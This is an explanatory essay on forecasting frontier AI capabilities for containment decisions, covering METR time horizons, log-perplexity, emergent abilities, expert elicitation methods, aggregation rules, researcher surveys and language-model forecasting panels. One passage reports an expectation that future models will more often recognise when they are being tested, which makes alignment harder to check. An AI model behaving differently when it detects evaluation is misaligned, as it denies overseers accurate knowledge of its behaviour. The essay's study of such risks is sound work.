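The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Other estimates from 2026 are close to four months. The table uses each estimate to extrapolate six months ahead from Opus 4.6.

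| Doubling time | 50% horizon after six months | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 50 hours | 56% |
| Four months | about 34 hours | 46% |
| 196 days | about 23 hours | 37% |

The last column assumes that doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds of success on any given task. In that case the S-curve reduces to

chance of success = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length),

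so a horizon of 50 hours gives 50 ÷ 90, or 56%.

The highest of the three forecast horizons is more than double the lowest. All three forecasts start from the same measurement of the same model, Opus 4.6, so testing it more carefully wouldn't close that gap. The 89-day trend reflects the recent acceleration but rests on fewer models, and METR calculated it before a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The 196-day trend uses more data, but much of it comes from a time when companies trained models quite differently. A forecaster who can't decide between the trends can weight them. For example, weights of 40% for each of the two faster trends and 20% for the slowest give a 48% chance that the next model completes the 40-hour task.

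METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. All three answers are above 16 hours, so a company making this forecast in February would have been predicting a number that METR could not have measured reliably in August.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published the new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, and over that period the three trends give about 62, 40 and 25 hours. A 40-hour week is very close to the middle one. The agreement may be partly luck, since METR changed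 the tasks in between and a working week is a round figure, but the slowest trend looks too slow.

Testing models on longer tasks doesn't settle whether the trend applies outside the test. METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. When it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers, and benchmarks favour tasks of this kind for the same reason.

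Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but these data measure real work, which METR's chart does not. They count more against forecasts that a model will soon run a research programme by itself than against forecasts of hacking, where an attempt to enter a system either works or fails and a model can train on thousands of such attempts.

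### Public models can hide a faster trend

Outsiders fit their trends to released models. Among these models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, have risen steadily. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, estimates the rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, close to GPT-6 Astra's actual score of 167.

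Unreleased models can show a different pace of progress from public ones. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to unreleased models' results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), abilities on the index Anthropic uses had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which lacked the newest unreleased models, was 1.7 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that abilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

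METR said the figure might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, the period used for comparison. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine it. Still, if a company's internal models are improving faster than its released ones, a government that relies on the public trend will expect the next dangerous model too late. The company can see its internal trend and should use that instead.

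### Why developers can predict loss

Developers have a more basic measure of progress than any benchmark. A base model, which is what pretraining produces, assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Testers run it on text that was not in its training data and see how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed. The average error over n tokens is

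log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ n) × the sum of log(probability given to each actual token).

A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same as a uniform guess between two tokens each time. Converting log-perplexity to perplexity requires the base of the logarithm. A log-perplexity of 1 means a perplexity of 2 in base 2, but about 2.7 with natural logarithms. Log-perplexities in the same base can be compared without converting them.

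This error falls smoothly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues described the relationship in 2022 with a formula that Pimpale and colleagues use to put models of different sizes on one scale:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is never completely predictable. The developer estimates the other constants from smaller training runs. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the number of parameters would halve the second term. A company can use formulas like this one, called scaling laws, to estimate the loss of a huge training run before paying for it.

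A scaling law predicts loss from the size of the model and its data, but not how large a model a company will build or when a better algorithm will shift the whole curve. For example, in a post on OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Loss then fell steeply in 2026. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier models at the end of 2025 would have expected almost no improvement.

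People inside OpenAI had better information than outsiders. When GPT-5.5 came out, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted extremely significant improvements in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He now attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, which OpenAI would have known about while outsiders still saw a flat trend.

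### Pachocki's case for log-perplexity

Pachocki gave the figures in November 2026 in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that log-perplexity is the best single measure of the general ability that pretraining creates, and that new abilities appear as log-perplexity falls. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the scores come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

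| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later, unnamed model | New results on open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet built | Unknown |

Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another, including some that OpenAI's staff had thought about for years. He also reports transformative hacking abilities at scores below 0.8.

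Based on this pattern, he expects the new, still unknown abilities mentioned earlier to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects alignment to become harder to check, because models will more often recognise a test. This range is 0.06 to 0.08 below 0.76, close to the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Log-perplexity remains useful across more generations of models than most benchmarks do. Pachocki observes that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern tests, and that GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used for those earlier models. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, considers log-perplexity a much better measure than compute because a large part of recent progress has come from using the same amount of compute more efficiently. Developers can also measure log-perplexity during pretraining, so an unexpected drop gives some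 warning before reinforcement learning brings out the model's capabilities.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss predicts particular abilities much less reliably than size predicts loss. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when two groups described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities arrive this way, a forecaster would have no trend to extrapolate from the small models.

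In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a task has 20 steps and earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% 36%, and at 99% 82%. The score rises sharply even though the skill at each step improves gradually. A tester who gave credit for each correct step would anticipate the rise.

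Schaeffer's argument is encouraging for forecasters who know which steps to measure, but it is less reassuring about danger, because an attacker usually needs every step to work. A model that completes 19 steps of a 20-step intrusion and fails at the last may do little damage, while a slightly better model gets in. For containment decisions, it may be best to use step-by-step scores for warning and all-or-nothing scores to describe the harm.

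Loss also hides individual abilities because it averages over every token. In a proof, one token in a thousand might decide whether the argument works. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right choice at those points from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by less than 0.004 (using natural logarithms), but it now gets the deciding step right half the time. Another model could achieve the same fall in loss by predicting punctuation slightly better. This is consistent with Owen's 2024 finding that, on BIG-bench, compute predicts the average score across tasks but not the score on a single task.

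Researchers can't yet get the missing information by examining the network itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Some researchers are looking inside networks for signs of an ability before it shows up in test scores, which could eventually give forecasters something better than an average.

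### Objections to the measure

The most immediate difficulty is comparing models from different companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way, which changes the score. Suppose a model's total error in predicting a certain word is 2 units. If the word is one token, the average error is 2 per token. If another company's model splits the word into two tokens and has the same total error, its average is 1, although it predicts the word no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that correcting for such differences changed perplexity by between 0% and more than 20%.

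The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the byte count doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing this. In the meantime, Microsoft has reported a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That comparison is fair because Microsoft uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and OpenAI gave it access to the test data, but few rivals will have either the method or the data.

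The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The steep fall in 2026 is probably less affected. In an experiment Willison describes, seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, split a sample of text into exactly the same number of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

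Companies also train on different material, so a test set of code favours models that have seen a lot of code. Pachocki says that the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. He used OpenAI's code because the company relies on those numbers most. A developer could also lower its score without improving its model by training on text that resembles the test, according to a teaching page from VIPS. Pachocki thinks developers should publish first and will then find ways to compare their base models. Microsoft's figure is a small step in that direction, but the risk of gaming would grow if the score determined what a company was allowed to build, as Pachocki proposes with common limits.

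A second objection is that the measure leaves out post-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, has greatly increased abilities without lowering perplexity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems and carry out long tasks, but log-perplexity reflected almost none of this improvement. This is the measure's most serious weakness for containment forecasts. A company that relied on it could give a model much more reinforcement learning and conclude from the unchanged score that the model was no more dangerous.

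The measure also doesn't show which ability will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would turn up at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's essay agrees that this was not clear in advance, but argues that falling loss is worth watching because it leads to new abilities that nobody has built a test for. That justifies treating a large fall in loss as a warning, but it doesn't make the chart a forecast of hacking skill, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it isn't one. Although the company had been tracking perplexity for years, an employee who works on the security of its agents wrote in September 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, that the suddenness of the jump in the models' hacking skills had more than surprised the company.

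Mowshowitz adds that loss and ability have both improved over time, so a chart would show them improving together even if one had little to do with the other. He doubts the chart shows that a fall in loss to 0.76 caused the mathematical results. To check whether lower loss was the cause, OpenAI could give the same post-training to several base models with different losses and test them all on the same unsolved problems. If only the models below about 0.76 made progress, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

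Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach it, with each small gain bringing a larger leap in intelligence. The unknown floor makes his range of 0.68 to 0.70 hard to interpret. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the removable error if the floor were 0.60, but 15% if it were 0.30. The first would be a far greater advance, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

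The expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 therefore has the same problem as the vague questions in the previous section, because "transformative" has no agreed meaning and the expectation gives no date. A company could make it usable by attaching tests. For instance, it could ask about the first base model to score below 0.70: how many of the company's 20 secret networks will that model break into after standard post-training? The company would still need other tests for abilities that nobody has thought of, and would have to design them with help from people who know where a model might cause trouble.

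## Consulting risk assessors and AI researchers

A company can extrapolate from its earlier models to estimate how many of its 20 secret networks the next one will break into. It has no past results to extrapolate from when estimating how much damage attackers would do with a stolen copy, or when forecasting abilities that no earlier model had. For these questions it has to ask people with relevant knowledge, usually through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities. The structure helps because people in an unstructured meeting tend to follow whoever speaks first, and afterwards nobody can reconstruct why the group settled on its number.

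### What each group knows

Specialists in a particular harm understand what has to happen for a model's answer to lead to injury or loss. A biosecurity specialist knows where trained people fail when working with a pathogen, and a security engineer knows how long hospitals take to install a fix. Neither necessarily knows what AI will be able to do next year. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They still chose specialists for their own study because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart.

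AI researchers know how companies train models and which technical obstacles they are overcoming. Most have no special knowledge of disease or crime, and few have much practice expressing their beliefs as probabilities. Researchers outside the companies usually see a frontier model only after its release.

Company staff see unreleased models, which may be improving faster than public ones, and they seem to expect more from these models than outsiders do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Inside information could explain the difference, but so could recruitment, since people who expect explosive progress have more reason to join a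 company that is trying to produce it. Twenty-five interviews can't separate the two explanations. Staff salaries and shares also depend on what the company decides.

Superforecasters are good at turning evidence into probabilities, and they usually have no stake in the result. But they depend on the material they are given, and they tend to start from how often similar events have happened, which is little help when there is no precedent.

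A panel for a containment decision therefore needs people from several of these groups. If the question has parts, the company can give each part to the people who know it. For example, it can ask the security engineer to estimate how long the fix will take and the employee to estimate what the model can do.

### Running a panel

Suppose the company wants to estimate the probability that, if its next model's weights leaked, attackers would use them to cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year. It starts by choosing a panel of risk assessors and AI researchers, and should record why it chose each person, because a manager can decide the result in advance by picking only optimists. Someone who isn't responsible for the containment decision should run the process.

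Everyone then gets the same briefing, which covers the exact question, the test results for earlier models, the forecast for the next one, and the state of the defences. If one panellist has seen a result that the others haven't, the panel's disagreement will come partly from differences in what they have read. The organiser should also try the wording on a few people who think aloud as they answer. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and raised their lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because they found that some kinds of AI harm already cost more than $10 billion in a year.

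Next, panellists write down their estimates privately. The main danger at this stage is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number you hear, even an arbitrary one. If the chief scientist opens the meeting by mentioning 1%, few people will say 20%. So the organiser collects every answer before sharing any of them, and leaves last year's estimate out of the briefing. It also helps to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, since people who start from a best guess tend to set the limits too close to it.

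The organiser then circulates the reasons along with the numbers. A panellist who said 20% may know that most hospitals keep their backups on the same network as their other machines, and one who said 0.1% may have assumed that the thieves would lack the computers to run the model. The others can check both claims. The panellists then revise their estimates or leave them unchanged, again privately. Finally, the organiser combines the estimates using a rule that everyone agreed on at the start.

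### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weighting

Most formal elicitations use a version of this sequence. The oldest version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Panellists never meet. A facilitator collects their estimates and reasons, removes the names, circulates a summary that includes the outliers' arguments, and asks for revisions, usually over two or three rounds. The best argument for Delphi is its anonymity, which lets a junior employee contradict the head of research without the other panellists knowing who did it.

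Delphi studies are slow and can be expensive, however. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A company that finishes a new model every two months would get the results after the model was already running. Agreement among the experts can also be misleading. People move towards the group's average partly because they have learned something and partly because being the outlier is uncomfortable, and the final numbers look the same in both cases.

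The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Anca Hanea and colleagues described in 2017, lets panellists talk to each other. Each person first researches the question and gives a private estimate with a lower and an upper limit. Many versions also ask how confident the person is that the truth lies between those limits. The group then discusses the differences with a facilitator, who tries to establish whether people disagree about the answer or have read the question differently. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree. Discussion clears up in minutes a misunderstanding that might last through two rounds of a Delphi panel, so IDEA suits a company with a few weeks to decide. A drawback is that panellists know who is speaking, and a confident talker can sway the rest.

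Roger Cooke's method, which he set out in a 1991 book, addresses a different problem, which is whose estimate deserves more weight. The organiser asks each expert a set of test questions from the same field, to which the organiser has the answers and the expert does not. For each one the expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. In outline,

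weight ∝ calibration score × information score.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. In the following example, the information scores are invented, and the calibration scores follow from the counts.

| Expert | Answers below, in lower part, in upper part, above | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
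|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 65% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2 | 35% |
| C | 6, 3, 4, 7 | below 0.000001 | 3 | about 0% |

C sounds the most precise of the three, so people in an informal meeting might well have deferred to C, but 13 of the 20 answers fell outside C's ranges.

Cooke's method weights experts by demonstrated skill rather than reputation, which is a strong advantage in a field with so many confident people. The weighting doesn't always change the answer. When Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, the weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted one, as Lorenz and Fritz note. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. A company could use unpublished results from its own earlier models, which would fairly test people who are predicting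 the next model's hacking score. But there is no comparable set of past cases for the damage a stolen frontier model would do, and someone who predicts benchmarks well may not know how criminals behave.

### Combining five estimates

Suppose that the panel's five revised estimates for the leak question are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. A spread this wide is quite normal for rare events. The mean is

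(0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 5 = 5.3%.

The median is 1%. A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. An event with probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the five estimates become roughly 0.001, 0.005, 0.010, 0.053 and 0.25. The fifth root of their product is 0.0146, which converts back to a probability of 0.0146 ÷ 1.0146, or about 1.4%.

If the company had agreed to contain the model whenever the chance exceeded 2%, the mean would set off the trigger and the other two rules would not. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than anything the panel said. The rules also react very differently when one person changes their mind:

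| Rule | Original estimates | If 20% becomes 40% | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The mean is right if the panellists hold rival views of how the world works and the company has no grounds for preferring any of them. If each of five views has a one-in-five chance of being correct, the overall chance of the harm is the average of the five estimates. The mean also suits a calculation of expected damage, because a 20% estimate raises the expected loss far more than a 0.1% estimate can lower it. Its weakness is that one careless or alarmist panellist can decide the result.

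The median is defensible when the organiser suspects that someone has misread the question or is trying to manipulate the outcome, because no single panellist can move it far. But it ignores how far apart the estimates are, so a well-informed panellist with a frightening and correct argument counts for no more than someone who said 1.1%.

The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members have seen the same evidence and differ mainly through errors of judgement, since these tend to multiply or divide the odds. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a new test result leads everyone to double their odds, the combined odds double too. With the ordinary mean, the order affects the result, as updating the five estimates and then averaging them gives 9.2%, whereas averaging first and then updating gives 10.1%. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a panellist who answers 0.001% out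 of bravado lowers the result greatly, and one who answers zero makes it zero whatever the others think. The organiser can prevent this by setting a minimum answer beforehand.

For containment, the mean is the safer default if the person with the high estimate has given a reason that the others have failed to rebut. If the reason turns out to be a misunderstanding, the organiser should correct it in the revision round, before the estimates are averaged. The company should choose how to combine the estimates before it sees them, or it will be tempted to choose the method that permits the launch. It should also publish the individual estimates, because an official who reads only "1.4%" would not know that one of the five experts said 20%.

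Small panels make all this worse. Without the panellist who said 20%, the mean falls from 5.3% to about 1.7%. Two simple checks are to recalculate the result with each panellist left out in turn and report the range, or to convene a second panel. Malcolm Murray and colleagues used a second panel in 2025, when they asked two groups of security experts how likely an attacker would be to develop malware successfully with the help of models of varying skill. Lorenz and Fritz report that the two panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A single panel would not have shown readers how heavily the answer depended on who was chosen.

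More people help less than one might expect if they all think alike. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n people is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent experts, and fifty are worth just under two. So a company with five AI researchers on its panel would do better to add one epidemiologist or fraud investigator than another 45 AI researchers.

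### What wording does to an answer

The surveys run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, are the best evidence of how much an answer depends on how the question is asked. The project surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and offered them payment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent got a random selection of questions, and often one of several wordings of the same question, chosen at random. For example, half of the respondents estimated the chance that a milestone would arrive by a given year, while the other half named the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving.

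The most striking difference is between researchers' answers to two similar-sounding questions: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. Since jobs consist of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be close. The table gives the years by which researchers, in aggregate, saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
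|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 dates as 45 and 120 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later paper by Grace and colleagues, gives the 2023 dates, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the latest ones. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 75 years to 56, but it has appeared in every round.

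Nobody has fully explained why the questions about tasks and occupations drew such different answers. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed several about particular jobs, and picturing a surgeon or a shop assistant at work may make complete automation seem further off. Whatever the cause, the wording shifted the answer by decades, far more than eight years of AI progress did. A company can easily check for this effect by giving half its panel one wording and half another. If the answers differ, the gap belongs in the uncertainty the company reports.

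Critics have raised two concerns about bias in the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts has a good answer to the second concern. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable machines also gave the same median chance of a disaster on that scale as the whole group, 5%.

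That shows the figure wasn't produced by a handful of activists, but not that it is accurate. AI Impacts says readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range of years, such as 2048 to 2103 for full automation, rather than a single median.

The surveys have two further drawbacks for decisions about one model. Portfolio reports that the latest round reached 19,874 addresses and got replies from 10% of them, and that staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The survey also took place in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was the leading model, and came out in September 2026, several model generations later.

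### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people every month to avoid stale answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028, has more than 300 experts. At an early count, they included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give probabilities or quantities and explain their answers. They wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

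Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so about one expert in 17 might have had inside information from a leading company. In the early rounds, the professional groups gave similar forecasts. About 7.8% of comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals differed far more. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. Choosing a panel by job title alone is therefore a poor way to capture disagreement. It would be better to ask candidates for a rough estimate first and include people from both ends of the range.

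Many of the panel's questions are resolved by a figure that someone else publishes. In spring 2026, for instance, panellists forecast the longest task, as measured by METR, that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Anyone who answered after that date could use evidence that earlier respondents lacked. A company that gets an important test result while it is collecting estimates should send the result to every forecaster and collect all the estimates again.

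Other questions have no outside data to settle them, so the institute resolves some by asking the panel. One such question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asks what percentage of panellists will say in December 2030 that each is closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to how the institute had worded and presented the question, and the institute later changed its report.

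Asking experts what share of the panel will report rapid progress, rather than how likely rapid progress is, could reverse a decision. An expert might put the probability of rapid progress at 10% but expect 23% of the panel to say that it happened, and so answer 23%. Another expert could give the same answer and put the probability at 40%. If a probability of 25% triggers containment, the second expert's probability would lead the company to contain the model and the first's wouldn't. A company that lets its experts judge the outcome should ask for the chance that a majority of them will say yes, which is at least a probability.

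### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, whose project is based at MIT, ran the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered and read their anonymous reasons. About 79% completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

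For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy in much of the world. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, affordable precautions. These are the average chances of a catastrophe by 2030:

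| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks without further precautions, and for five of them even with precautions.

These numbers are alarming but less precise than they look. A $100 billion loss and a million deaths are very different events, and an expert who had the financial loss in mind would reasonably give a higher number. Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but that one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The panelists had also chosen to work on AI risk and were rating the dangers they knew best,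 so they were probably more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief and do not claim that they match real frequencies.

A company can't use the 21.5% figure to decide how to contain one model, because the figure covers all AI everywhere for five years. Comparing the columns is more useful, since the same people made both estimates and much of their bias probably cancels out. They thought that "pragmatic" precautions would remove nearly half the risk from dangerous capabilities. Even this comparison is imprecise, because the study didn't define "pragmatic" and each expert may have imagined different precautions. A company that wants to know whether containment is worthwhile should ask its panel to estimate the risk both with and without it, and should specify the containment in detail.

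### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tried to make elicitation faster by replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, whose first version appeared in February 2026, a panel consists of five copies of one model, each instructed to answer as a different kind of expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy, the facilitator, summarises the estimates and reasons without attribution, and the panel answers again. The study's runs cost about $530 in total, and most took minutes.

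Lorenz and Fritz's main test used hacking benchmarks with known results. They hid one AI system's score, showed a panel of language models the other systems' scores with a description of each, and asked for the missing score. Across three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the models were asked to recall scores on one benchmark without any context, their errors were about three or four times as large, so the panels were not just remembering published results.

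They also repeated studies that had used human experts. On Murray's malware question, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5 points on average, much less than the human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1 differed from the same human panel by 12.8 points.

The failures matter more for containment because they occur where a company would most need help. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names and descriptions of the AI systems, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels had relied on what they knew about particular systems, and nobody has published anything about a model still in training. On CyberGym, the largest of the benchmarks, the worst errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, which is the situation facing anyone who forecasts a next-generation model.

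Open-ended quantities also caused problems. In a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, experts were told that ten criminal groups would be active without a very capable model and estimated how many would be active with one. The median human estimate was 30. GPT-5.1's estimate was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175, and their written reasons were too similar to explain the gap.

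The study also shows how a panel can draw a member away from the right answer. The briefing for one question gave the average ransom among victims who pay, $550,000, and the share who pay, 30%. The question concerned the amount when victims pay, but four of the five panellists in each AI panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. In the Opus panel, the one panellist that had read the question correctly initially answered $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. With clearer wording, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000. The reasoning records made the mistake easy to trace, which would have been much harder with a human panel after the session had ended.

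Five personas are not equivalent to five experts, because personas running on the same model give similar answers. They differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary, while two different models playing the same persona still differed by 4.4 points. Close agreement within one model is therefore a poor guide to how certain the answer is. The panellists' ranges were also too narrow to trust, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

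Given these results, a company could sensibly use language models to rehearse an expert elicitation, find ambiguous wording, and update a human panel's estimates after a new test result. It should use models from several developers and keep their first-round answers. It still needs people to estimate the chance that an unprecedented model causes a disaster, and it should be especially wary of asking a model to judge how dangerous its own successor will be.

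### Interests and secrets

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Excluding them would waste their knowledge, so it is better to have staff write the briefing and answer the panel's questions while outsiders make the estimates. If staff do give estimates, the organiser can report the result with and without those estimates. Panellists should declare their shares, employers and funders, and the company should pay them the same whatever they conclude. Outsiders have interests too. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the danger being large, and a security consultant may sell the defences that a high estimate would justify.

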